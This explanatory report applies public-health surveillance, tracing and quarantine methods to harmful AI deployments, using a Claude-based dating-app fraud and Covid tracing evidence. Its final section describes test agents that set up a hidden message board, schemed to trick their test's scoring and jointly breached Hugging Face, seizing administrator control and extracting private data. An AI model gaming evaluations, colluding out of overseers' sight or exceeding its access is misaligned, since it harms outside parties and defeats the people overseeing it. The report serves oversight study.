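# Monitoring and Containing Harmful AI Deployments at Scale

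## What it means to track, trace and contain an AI system

Monitoring and containing AI systems means finding the harmful ones among the very large number in use, working out who runs each one, and stopping it. Companies that host AI models already do some of this, and researchers have proposed more methods. Many of the ideas come from public health, which has long had to find scattered cases of harm in a population, trace them to a source and separate them from everyone else. Much of the concern is about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as browsers, code and messages.

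A fraud that came to light in September 2026 illustrates the work involved. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* tells the stories of two men who used the dating app Romi. Max Aurel, a logistics worker in Chicago, had been on the app for less than a minute when a woman video-called him. After two minutes the call cut off and the app asked him to buy credits. Profiles he had never chosen wrote to him first, and replies came about 30 seconds after each of his messages, at any hour. A construction worker in Texas asked all his matches for a date or a video call, but they all preferred to stay on the app. Both men grew suspicious and left, but Romi advertised its profiles as human, so neither had a model or an AI company to complain about.

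The rest of the information was in the records of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a studio in China ran more than 20 such apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, its 4,700 or more AI personas exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. About three-quarters of the profiles were Claude, and paid workers handled the video calls. Anthropic was the provider, the company that hosts a model and holds the records of its use. The studio was the operator, the person or organisation that deploys an agent and holds the account it runs on. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not publicly name the studio. CNA traced the Google Play listings for two of the apps to a company with a virtual-office address in South Dakota.

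Victims could see the harm but not its source. Anthropic handled the studio's requests but could not easily recognize the harm, because the studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play service and no single conversation revealed the deception or the payment scheme. According to NDTV's *Dating App Scams Use Gig Workers, AI Chatbots To Deceive Thousands*, the unusual number of requests from one account drew attention. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a network in Cambodia posed as a dating agency for young Indonesian men, partly by using an automated chatbot.

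### Four steps

Handling a case like this takes four steps, each of which works on what the step before it produced.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Records of use, complaints, incident reports, samples of AI output | An alarm about a suspected case |
| Tracing | The alarm, and records that tie activity to accounts | The account, operator or model responsible, and a list of others linked to it |
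| Isolation | The identified system and its links | A system that can no longer act or reach others, with its records kept |
| Release | The isolated system, and evidence of what went wrong | Normal service, service under conditions, or permanent removal |

Surveillance here means, as in public health, the continuous collection and analysis of data on harm in a population. It differs from monitoring individuals, although the same records can be used for both. It measures harm by counting incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits.

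Tracing can go backward, from an observed action or output to the account, operator or model behind it, which is called attribution. It can also go forward, from the source to whoever or whatever it has had contact with, as contact tracers do with the people an infected person has met. In the dating case, the backward path was unclear because the studio bought access to Claude through resellers. Digital Trends' *Looking for love?* reports that a security researcher, Matthew Gore-Kormanik, started from the apps instead and found that several supposedly separate ones shared code and servers.

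Isolation separates a known case, while quarantine separates one that may have been in contact with a known case but might prove harmless. Both are ways to contain a problem, which means stopping further harm or spread even if the cause remains. Anthropic's bans cut the studio off from Claude but did nothing to its apps. NDTV found one of them, Kira, still on Google Play on 17 September. The studio had also always used other companies' models for its pictures and the suggested replies its workers tapped. Anthropic passed its findings to those companies, and to Apple and Google, because a single provider can isolate only its own part of the operation.

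Release from containment matters a great deal to a customer whose account a provider suspended by mistake, or to a business whose otherwise useful agent went wrong once. Someone then has to decide what evidence is enough to restore the account or let the agent run again. The question rarely comes up for a fraud ring, because no provider wants to restore its access.

### Five things that may need containing

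The dating network was a case of human misuse, in which an operator with a dishonest plan used a model that roughly followed its instructions. Shutting off the model leaves such an operator free to act. Anthropic describes another operator, who resold covert access to US models to life-science researchers in countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities.

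A running agent is easier to contain, at least when it runs alone. It is a process on a computer, with an account and passwords or keys, and whoever controls the computer can end the process and cancel the keys. But any other agents it has started will keep running.

A model is a file that can be copied, and anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware without going through a provider. Anthropic reports that a consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a telephone-surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models on the service's premises, and Anthropic acknowledged that banning the consultant did not affect it.

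Containment can also target an instruction or strategy. Agents leave messages and files for one another, so a forbidden shortcut that one agent writes down may remain after that agent is gone. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central danger in large groups of agents. Deleting the agent that first wrote down the shortcut achieves little if other agents can still read it.

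The fifth is content, such as a faked recording, a false news item or a persona's photograph. Once it exists, it no longer depends on an AI system, and people spread it further by forwarding it.

Only some of these spread as a disease does, with each case producing further cases. A strategy spreads this way when an agent that adopts it also passes it on. According to Wu and colleagues, this requires both a channel that carries the strategy and a recipient that will act on it. Content spreads from person to person in much the same way. An agent spreads only if it launches or recruits other agents. Copies of models and human misuse can be widespread, but mostly without one case causing another. Ten thousand people may download the same file from one public site, and twenty fraud rings may start independently because the same tool became cheap. Stopping one of those rings does not prevent the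 next, because the rings did not start one another. As with a contaminated water supply, the useful response is to shut off the shared source.

The distinction is less clear when operators learn from each other. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a method of running largely automated cyberattacks, used in a campaign it suspected was state-sponsored. Its September 2026 report finds the same method in every class of attacker it investigated. The report does not establish how many attackers copied the method and how many developed it independently.

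### Counting cases and judging alarms

Five measures recur in any discussion of these methods. The numbers in the examples here are invented.

Incidence is the number of new incidents in a period divided by exposure, the amount of use in that period, such as miles driven or conversations held. Three incidents in ten million conversations give an incidence of 0.3 per million. If the next month has six incidents in thirty million conversations, the count doubles but the incidence falls to 0.2 per million. Much public information about AI harm gives only a count, without the exposure needed to calculate incidence. Examples include the 25,000 people in the dating case and almost any tally of banned accounts.

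The reproduction number, written R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes. If ten agents pass a strategy to fifteen others, R is 1.5. Below 1, the spread dies out: with R at 0.8, ten cases lead to eight, those to about six, and the expected total settles at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 50. In the simplest models R is a product of three factors:

R = contacts per hour × chance that a contact leads to adoption × hours a case stays active

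An agent that contacts six others an hour, persuades one in ten and stays active for five hours has an R of 3. Restricting it to one contact an hour lowers R to 0.5, even if its strategy remains just as persuasive. Isolation reduces the contact rate, training agents to refuse reduces the share who are persuaded, and quick detection shortens the time an agent stays active.

R is an average, so it can hide large differences between agents. In the experiments in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a few agents did most of the spreading; the three most active directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others. Finding those three early would do more to contain the spread than finding thirty typical cases. A falling R also doesn't prove that countermeasures worked. In those experiments, R fell below 1 simply because the supply of uninfected agents was running out.

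The other three measures describe a detector. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that set off an alarm: a detector that catches 95 of 100 scam accounts has a sensitivity of 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set it off: one harmless account in a hundred, say, or 1%. Both figures sound good. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, can be dismal all the same, because it depends on how rare the harm is. With sensitivity s, false-positive rate f, and a share p of accounts that are harmful:

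positive predictive value = s·p ÷ (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 run scams. Its detector catches 95 of those, but also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless accounts, or 9,999. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, about 0.9%. If the provider suspended every flagged account, it would suspend more than a hundred harmless accounts for each scam account. Cutting the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, would raise the share of correct alarms to only about 49%. A first alarm about a rare harm can therefore justify a closer look, but it seldom justifies much more.

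### The comparison with public health and its limits

People have applied public health to AI for different purposes. Wagner, Doerr and Schmit (2024), in *AI Governance*, take from it principles for judging policy. One is harm reduction, which means choosing a workable measure over an ideal one that practical obstacles block. On that basis, they argue for starting with voluntary standards, which can keep up with the technology better than statutes can, and adding legal incentives to make up for weak enforcement. They also draw on public-health ethics, where weighing a person's privacy against a common benefit is a long-standing problem, on research into the social causes of ill health, and on One Health, the approach that treats the health of people, animals and the environment as connected. They do not propose tracing or quarantine, and their article is more useful for judging whether a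 measure is fair than for finding a harmful agent.

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) covers how to measure exposure to AI, drawing on the study of air pollution rather than infection. In epidemiology, "exposure" can mean a person's contact with a possible cause of harm or benefit. Parikh and colleagues distinguish personal exposure, such as asking a chatbot for medical advice, from ambient exposure, such as having an algorithm rule on one's insurance claim. People who never use a chatbot can still have a lot of ambient exposure. The researchers' strongest criticism is that existing data don't represent the whole population. Company logs cover only active users, which they compare to studying smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone, and no nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health. They also point out that drug regulation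 gives researchers independent access to data through mandatory reporting, whereas AI companies control the data needed to study their products.

The comparison with infectious disease is newer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) sorts types of incident into six phases modelled on the life of an infectious hazard, and Wu and colleagues at a Tencent security laboratory apply the idea to agents themselves. They acknowledge that their evidence is partial. They showed that information could cross between supposedly separate test runs, and that agents often continued a harmful course of action that the researchers had planted in the agents' working history. They did not observe a strategy spreading unaided through a population of agents.

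Even for things that do spread, the comparison with disease fails in several ways. A virus changes as it passes between hosts, and some people catch it more easily than others, whereas copies of a model are identical. A message that diverts one agent may therefore well divert every other agent built on the same model and set up in the same way. This also helps defenders, because a provider that corrects a model can quickly correct every copy it hosts.

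People who run harmful AI deployments can also learn how they are being detected and deliberately evade it, which a virus cannot do. The dating studio built screens that appeared only while an app store was reviewing its apps, varied the code across versions so that similarity checks would not link them, and tracked which customers had begun to suspect a bot. When operators adapt like this, a detector's sensitivity on last year's cases may be a poor guide to its sensitivity on this year's.

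A measles outbreak ends partly because people who recover cannot catch the disease again, but Wu and colleagues assume that agents gain no lasting immunity when they return to safe behaviour. Wiping an agent's memory and restarting it leaves it as susceptible as before. If the agent can still reach the file containing the bad strategy, it can pick the strategy up again, so the operator has to close that channel before releasing the agent.

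AI systems are in one respect easier to contain than people, because many run on the computers of a few companies, and a provider can cut off an account without entering anyone's home or asking anyone to be patient. This advantage does not extend to models on private hardware, like the ones in Mali, and it weakens when requests pass through intermediaries. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, both its competitors, secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. By its count, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. If so, a customer harmed by one of those answers would have complained to a company whose model had not written it, while Anthropic, which could stop the traffic, would have had only a false name on the account.

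## What contact tracing and quarantine achieved in epidemics, and at what cost

When a new disease appears, health authorities usually have no vaccine or treatment. They can still isolate people who fall ill, trace the people those patients have met, and quarantine those contacts. SARS, a severe respiratory disease that emerged in 2002, killed at least 800 people before authorities stopped it this way in 2003. Covid-19 kept spreading even though many governments built far larger tracing systems. Much of the reason is that people pass on the two diseases at different stages of infection.

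### The containment condition

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, used two quantities to work out how transmission early in an infection limits what isolation can do. R0 is the reproduction number at the start of an outbreak, before anyone is immune or has taken countermeasures. Theta (θ) is the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or comes from people who never develop any.

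An average case causes R0 new infections, of which θR0 happen before symptoms and (1 − θ)R0 after. Suppose health workers isolate a share p of cases as soon as symptoms appear, and that isolation stops all further transmission from those people. They prevent p(1 − θ)R0 infections, which leaves

R = R0[1 − p(1 − θ)]

The outbreak shrinks if R is below 1. Rearranging gives the share of cases that health workers must isolate:

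p > (1 − 1/R0) ÷ (1 − θ)

With an R0 of 3, p must exceed 67% if nobody transmits before symptoms, and 95% if 30% of transmission occurs before symptoms. Once θ reaches one third, even isolating every case at onset only holds R at 1, because each person has already infected one other on average. Isolation alone, however thorough, can contain an outbreak only if θ is less than 1/R0.

Fraser and colleagues estimated both quantities for four diseases. The last column below is 1/θ, the R0 at which even perfect isolation no longer contains the disease.

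| Disease | Estimated R0 | Estimated θ | R0 at which perfect isolation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 in Hong Kong | under 11% | above 9 |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | under 20% | above 5 |
| Pandemic influenza | no more than 21 | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| HIV | no more than about 5 | over 80% | below 1.25 |

Some of these inputs are rough. The upper limit for influenza comes from one outbreak in a boys' boarding school, and part of the timing comes from an unpublished experiment in a Soviet laboratory. The contrast between SARS and the others is large enough to hold despite this. The amount of virus in SARS patients seemed to peak five to ten days after they fell ill, so there was time to isolate them first. With an R0 of 3 and θ at 11%, promptly isolating 75% of cases would have been enough to control the outbreak.

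Prompt isolation matters because in practice θ has to include all transmission before isolation, including during the days a sick person spends at home or at work. In Hong Kong, delays of two days or more between falling ill and entering hospital persisted throughout the SARS outbreak. SARS could be contained despite such delays, but influenza could not, because people can pass it on within a couple of days of catching it.

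Covid-19 was also hard to contain by isolating people with symptoms. *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* (2021), by one of the researchers who evaluated England's tracing app, reports that up to around half of infections came from people who had no symptoms at the time. If that share, θ, is one half, even perfect isolation of everyone with symptoms fails to contain the epidemic once R0 reaches 2. At an R0 of 3, it would leave R at 1.5, and the epidemic would keep growing.

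### What tracing adds, and what delay takes away

Contact tracing can prevent early transmission that isolation misses, because people who caught the disease from a known case can go into quarantine before they show symptoms. How much this helps depends on how soon tracers reach them.

Suppose R0 is 3, 40% of transmission happens before symptoms (θ = 0.4), and health workers isolate 90% of cases at onset. R is then 1.38, so the outbreak still grows. Suppose tracers also reach half of all newly infected people. If they reach them before they have infected anyone, R falls to 0.69. If they reach them when half of the presymptomatic transmission has already happened, R is 0.99, which barely contains the outbreak. If they reach the same number of people only as symptoms begin, R is 1.29, little better than with no tracing.

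The example also overstates the benefit of tracing because it treats isolation and tracing as independent, an assumption that Fraser and colleagues found can substantially inflate the estimate. A patient who is never isolated also names no contacts, so both measures miss the same chain of infection. In their simulation of individual people, which accounted for this, tracing could cut transmission by up to a further factor of four when isolation was more than 90% effective. That is still a best case because it assumes every contact is traced immediately. For diseases with very high θ, such as HIV, neither measure reduced transmission much.

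*Impact of delays on effectiveness of contact tracing strategies for COVID-19* (Kretzschmar, Rozhnova and colleagues, 2020) added realistic delays to a model of the Dutch epidemic. A later review, *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing*, summarises the results. The model assumed that 40% of transmission came before symptoms and that physical distancing had already lowered R to 1.2. Tracing every contact with no delay in testing or tracing lowered R to 0.8, and 80% coverage did about as well. With a two-day wait for testing, R stayed below 1 only if tracing took at most one more day or reached at least 80% of contacts. With a wait of three days or more, even perfect tracing could not get R below 1.

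An expert who commented on the study for the Science Media Centre accepted its central message about speed but noted that the model omitted how soon people seek a test, how many share a household and how well they comply. The three-day limit is therefore specific to this model and its starting value of R. A country that had already reduced R to 1.05 could trace contacts more slowly, while one at 1.5 could not rely on tracing at all.

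### What England's tracing app achieved

The NHS COVID-19 app, launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020, was an attempt to remove the delay. Phones used short-range Bluetooth radio signals to record other phones nearby. When a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, the app warned recent contacts to quarantine. *The effect of notification window length on the epidemiological impact* gives the basic criterion for a risky encounter as at least fifteen minutes within two metres, adjusted for how infectious the infected person probably was that day.

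*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers the app's use up to the end of December 2020. About 16.5 million people, 28% of the population, used the app regularly, and it sent around 1.7 million warnings. About 6% of the people warned later reported a positive test, close to the 6.9% among close contacts found by manual tracing. The app also reached more people per consenting case, 4.4 compared with 1.8 for manual tracing.

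They estimated the cases averted in two ways. The first used the number of warnings sent, the share of recipients who were infected, how early the warnings came and how far people obeyed them. It gave 284,000 cases averted, with a plausible range of 108,000 to 450,000. The second compared neighbouring local authorities with different rates of app use, and gave 594,000, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000. England and Wales recorded about 1.9 million cases in the same period.

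Both methods have a weakness. The calculation depends on how well people followed quarantine rules, and surveys disagree about that. In one UK survey, only 11% of people in quarantine reported following the rules properly, while 65% intended to. Other surveys put adherence above 80%. With no direct measurement of what app users did, Wymant and colleagues settled on an intermediate scenario in which quarantine prevented 61% of transmission.

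The comparison of areas could mislead because people who install a tracing app may also be more careful in other ways. The researchers tested for this and found that areas' later uptake of the app was correlated with their case numbers before it existed. The correlation disappeared when they compared only neighbouring areas with similar earlier case numbers. They could not rule out that behaviour in those areas diverged later for other reasons, which would make the higher estimate too high. The app may also have made people keep their distance to avoid a warning, an effect the lower estimate leaves out.

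A change to the NHS COVID-19 app provides a little evidence that its warnings worked. At the end of October 2020 its managers lowered the threshold for a warning, and the number of warnings per case rose 2.9-fold. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the app's effect rose 2.4- to 2.8-fold. An increase is what one would expect if the warnings worked, but a national lockdown and a new variant arrived in the same weeks.

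Kendall and colleagues extended the calculation to the app's whole first year and estimated that it averted about a million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital admissions and 9,600 deaths. They assumed that a warning led the average user to cut risky contacts by 60% until May 2021 and by 40% afterwards, and that every other policy would have stayed the same without the app. If the government would have responded to a steeper rise in cases by locking down earlier, the app prevented fewer infections than estimated but may have spared people some weeks of restrictions.

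Estimates in the hundreds of thousands are credible, even though only 28% of the population used the app. Both people in an encounter need it, so if people mixed at random, it could register only about 8% of encounters. But small reductions in R compound, and lowering R by just 3% would leave new infections about 26% lower after ten rounds of transmission. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the estimates rely on guesses about behaviour. The effect also varies by country and period. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* estimates that Canada's app averted at most 10,894 infections in six provinces between March and July 2021.

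### The cases lost to a spreadsheet

A spreadsheet error in England accidentally created something close to a national controlled trial of contact tracing, which no government ran on purpose. In late September 2020, a spreadsheet used by Public Health England reached its maximum size, and nearly 16,000 positive results did not reach the tracing system on time. The patients still learned their results, but tracers were late to contact them and the people they had met. By chance, the error affected some areas much more than others.

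Fetzer and Graeber (2021) compared those areas in *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*. They counted 15,841 missed cases, about a fifth of all cases at the time, and found that infections and deaths rose faster in areas more affected by the error. They estimated that proper tracing was associated with 63% fewer new infections and 66% fewer deaths over the following six weeks, relative to the cases the system had missed. Their *Non-Technical Summary* estimates that the error led to more than 125,000 additional infections and 1,500 additional deaths.

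Two years later, *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) used individual records to study the same error. It followed 15,285 delayed cases, their contacts and their contacts' contacts, and compared them with 43,742 cases from the same days that were processed normally. Tracing took a median of six days from the test for the delayed cases and three for the others. The people most at risk from the delay were those whom unwarned contacts went on to meet. Their overall infection rate was nearly the same in both groups, 5.8% and 5.7%. It was higher for the delayed cases only outside the household, at 7.9% against 5.9%. The study found no significant difference in deaths or hospital admissions among these contacts' contacts.

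The two results differ greatly. Fetzer and Graeber's total is about eight extra infections for each missed case. In Findlater and colleagues' records, a difference of two percentage points among 1,388 people outside the household is about 28 extra infections in total. Onward transmission over six weeks would multiply that number, but hardly by a factor of thousands. For both results to be right, nearly all of the extra infections must have passed through people who were never recorded as contacts.

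The null result is stronger evidence about England's tracing system in that month than about contact tracing in general. Cases in the study named only about three contacts each, mostly from their own households, and tracers completed only about half of the contact records. People whom cases had been near in a bar or on a bus would not appear in these records. The study also compared slow tracing with slower tracing. If three days was already too late, as Kretzschmar and colleagues' model suggests it could be, a further three days would make little difference.

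Findlater and colleagues also object to the larger figure of 125,000. Fetzer and Graeber identified affected cases by test dates between 20 and 27 September, but the lost files dated from 25 September to 2 October. Cases were also rising at different speeds across the country, so when areas are compared, some of the growth attributed to the error may have happened anyway. The 125,000 is best read as an upper estimate, and the individual records are stronger evidence for the contacts they cover.

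### How far to trust the estimates

*Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* reviewed 13 British studies of contact tracing and found the evidence inconclusive. Twelve were modelling studies, and all of them reported a modest benefit provided that tracing was well run and people complied. The other, a natural experiment on a failure of the tracing system, did not point to a benefit.

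The models' agreement that tracing reduces infections is weaker evidence than it seems, because any model that assumes quarantined people infect fewer others will produce this result. Such models are useful for working out what has to be true for tracing to work and how fast the benefit disappears as delays grow, but they cannot establish that people in a real city stayed at home.

Observational studies often can't isolate the effect of contact tracing because governments rarely introduced it by itself. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* notes that such studies report the results of tracing together with those of other measures. *Effectiveness of testing, contact tracing and isolation interventions among the general population* describes a study of 313 Chinese cities in the first half of 2020 that found fewer new cases where tracing was stricter, but those cities were probably stricter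 about many other measures too.

Nunns, Febrey and colleagues (2026) looked beyond Covid-19 in *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing to Reduce Transmission of Infectious Diseases*. They reviewed 86 studies that had a comparison group and focused on the 55 best controlled. For most outcomes, the tracing studied did no better than the alternative, which was often another form of tracing. The results for tuberculosis were more encouraging. Seven studies measured its prevalence, and six of them found a decrease, though four of the seven were of weak quality. All six that found a decrease involved home visits.

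The case for contact tracing is strongest for diseases whose biology suits it, such as SARS. In England, it probably prevented a worthwhile share of Covid-19 infections without coming close to controlling the epidemic. Estimates of that effect are accurate to within a factor of two or three at best.

### What governments did with the data

Much less research exists on the harm. Nunns and colleagues found only two studies that measured unintended consequences of tracing, and neither was about tuberculosis or Covid-19. The events in Singapore, Israel and South Korea are on public record, but nobody can weigh them against the infections prevented the way one can compare two drugs.

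Singapore launched its app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. Phones running it exchanged coded identifiers that the health ministry could turn back into phone numbers once a patient had uploaded their contact log. Ministers assured the public that the data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a home affairs minister, Desmond Tan, told parliament that police could obtain it for criminal investigations under existing law. The government then acknowledged that police had already done so in a murder case. By that time nearly four in five residents had joined the programme, many because of the earlier promise. The next month, parliament passed a law that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime. The law narrowed the power considerably and applied only while the tracing programme ran, but it still put into law an exception that people had not known about when they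 signed up.

In March 2020 the Israeli government authorised the Shin Bet, its internal security service, to find people who had been near a patient, using mobile-phone data it already collected for counterterrorism. Nobody had to install anything or consent. In April the Supreme Court ruled that this could not continue without proper legislation, which the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed in July. In March 2021 the court restricted the tracking to patients who would not cooperate with human tracers. The method was fast and reached people whom a patient could not name, but phone-network location was too imprecise indoors to reliably distinguish people sharing a room from people in neighbouring flats. People complained of being ordered to quarantine over meetings that had never taken place.

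In South Korea, the problem was how much officials published about patients. During a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, the government had kept hospital names secret. The country then changed the law to let officials combine phone locations, card payments and camera footage, and to require them to publish where patients had been. In early 2020 local governments sent out alerts with a patient's age, sex and movements, sometimes to the minute. Readers identified some of the patients and speculated online about their private lives, including possible affairs. In March the National Human Rights Commission criticised the detail as excessive, and health officials told local governments to leave out home addresses and other identifying facts.

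Publishing data from contact tracing also hindered the public health response in May 2020, when an outbreak began in Seoul nightclubs, several of which gay men frequented. Officials used phone records to find more than 10,000 people who had been in the area, but many feared that a test would expose them to their families or employers. The city began to offer anonymous testing so that they would come forward.

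### Exposure notification without a central list

Engineers and health officials elsewhere looked for a way to warn contacts without telling the state who they were. Apple and Google built the most widely used version into their phones in 2020, and England's app ran on it. It works as follows:

1. Each phone creates a new random key every day. From the key it derives a series of short codes, and it switches to a new code roughly every fifteen minutes so that nobody can follow the phone by its signal.
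2. The phone broadcasts its current code over Bluetooth. Other phones nearby store the code with the date, the duration and the strength of the signal, which gives a rough idea of distance.
3. A user who tests positive can agree to share the result. The phone then uploads its own daily keys for the days when the user was probably infectious. It does not upload the codes it has collected from others.
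4. Every phone with the app regularly downloads the keys of people who have tested positive, regenerates their codes and looks for matches in its own store.
5. If it finds a match, the phone estimates the risk from distance, duration and timing. Above a set threshold, it displays a warning.

The matching happens on the phone of the person at risk. The central server holds random keys from people who tested positive, but no record of whom they met. Police who seized the server could not reconstruct anyone's contacts the way Singapore's health ministry could.

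Health authorities lost information in exchange. They did not know whom the app had warned, so they could not telephone those people, ask about symptoms or check whether they needed food or money. In England, people contacted by a human tracer had a legal duty to isolate, but an app warning was only advice because nobody could identify who had received it. Authorities also learned little about where infections were happening, because the app did not record users' locations. A separate feature that let people scan a code on entering a venue provided some of this information, but by 20 January 2021 it had led to alerts about only 226 venue events.

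The privacy protections that made the app easier to accept also made it harder to show that it worked. Kendall and colleagues had only anonymous totals, so they could not tell how many of the people the app warned had already heard from a human tracer, or whether one user had entered several positive tests on different days. They knew a warned person's infection status only if that person later reported a positive test. Most importantly, they had almost no data on what people did after a warning, so their estimate depends heavily on assumed adherence.

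The app's design also failed to protect people from mistaken quarantine. If 6% of those warned later reported a positive test, most of the other 94% were probably not infected, though some were infected and never tested. Over the first year the app sent about seven million warnings, or seven for each case that Kendall and colleagues think it averted. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App* describes users' complaints that wrong alerts kept them at home for ten days and cost them income.

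### When tracing worked

The app's clearest advantage was speed. Its warnings usually arrived within four hours of a positive result, whereas manual tracers in autumn 2020 typically finished with a contact three days after the patient's test. No app could shorten the wait for the test, but linking the app to testing helped somewhat. When a test ordered through the NHS app came back positive, the process of warning contacts started automatically once the user had agreed.

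Staffing also limited manual tracing. Kendall and colleagues found that English tracers reached fewer contacts per case whenever cases surged. The app did not have this limit, but it could not reach children under 16 or anyone without a suitable phone. Human tracers could also find more cases by asking about a longer period. They normally asked about the two days before symptoms began, but a Belgian programme reviewed by Nunns and colleagues asked about up to seven days and found 42% more cases among contacts.

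Official figures can overstate the coverage of contact tracing. *Successful contact tracing systems for COVID-19 rely on effective quarantine and isolation* points out that they usually give the share of known contacts whom tracers reached, and omit everyone the patient could not remember. A system that reaches 90% of named contacts may still miss most of the strangers who shared a train with the patient. In England, local knowledge made up for some of the national service's failures. Councils set up teams to find patients the service had not reached, and *A Bayesian multivariate factor analysis model for causal inference* describes how several of them sent staff to knock on doors when nobody answered the telephone.

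People also had to keep taking part. App use in England and Wales rose to 18 million in early July 2021, after many venues had begun to require visitors to leave their details. Warnings then rose sharply along with infections, newspapers began writing of a "pingdemic", and users started to turn tracing off. The number of phones with tracing turned on fell from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million by late September. Kendall and colleagues also estimate that only 40 to 55% of users who reported a positive result through the app agreed to let it warn their contacts.

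People who are warned in time must also be able to act on the warning. A cleaner paid by the hour with no sick pay loses a week's wages or more by staying at home, probably for an infection she doesn't have. Wymant and colleagues conclude that isolation and quarantine can be effective only with financial support, and they name material help and wider uptake as the surest ways to improve the programme. From late September 2020, England offered £500 to people on low incomes who had to isolate and could not work from home, with fines of £1,000 or more for breaking the rules.

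## How harmful behaviour spreads between AI agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 agents found a shared place to leave messages, and most of those still using it when the attack began joined in. The attack is the best-documented case of a harmful strategy spreading between agents, and the published reports are detailed enough to analyse its spread like that of a disease.

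### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some safeguards turned off. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

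The behaviour began on 12 May, during training, when an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note in a shared software store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and later that month an OpenAI team noticed an agent leaving one. On 27 June a security alarm alerted staff that agents were using the store as a message board during an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents overloaded the store on 4 July. The next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it and replaced it with an empty one. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to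 act on.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traced the agents' new board to a single agent with an impossible task, which posted a request for help at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July. The three researchers, from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted, and within six hours, 76 had. Many more joined as OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July.

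In the board's first hours, the agents mostly worked together on valid solutions to their tasks, although OpenAI had not meant them to collaborate. By 10 July, most of their messages were about ways to trick the test's scoring. They turned to Hugging Face because they expected records stored there to reveal how the scoring worked. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face, and another repeated it and posted the result. That day, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

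Most of the activity ended at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended these runs, but they do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions, the last at 14:14 UTC that day.

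Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, though network traffic does not identify the provider behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, another alarm about unusual activity inside OpenAI led its staff to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. The day after, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI made its part public on 21 July.

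OpenAI therefore began stopping the runs 22 days after the June alarm and six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The company has since begun monitoring agents' written reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. In June, staff investigated an alarm, found the message board and let the run continue.

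### What investigators could not reconstruct

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate what share of the agents took part, because OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands but withheld the exact number. If it launched 20,000 or more, at most 6% used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in it.

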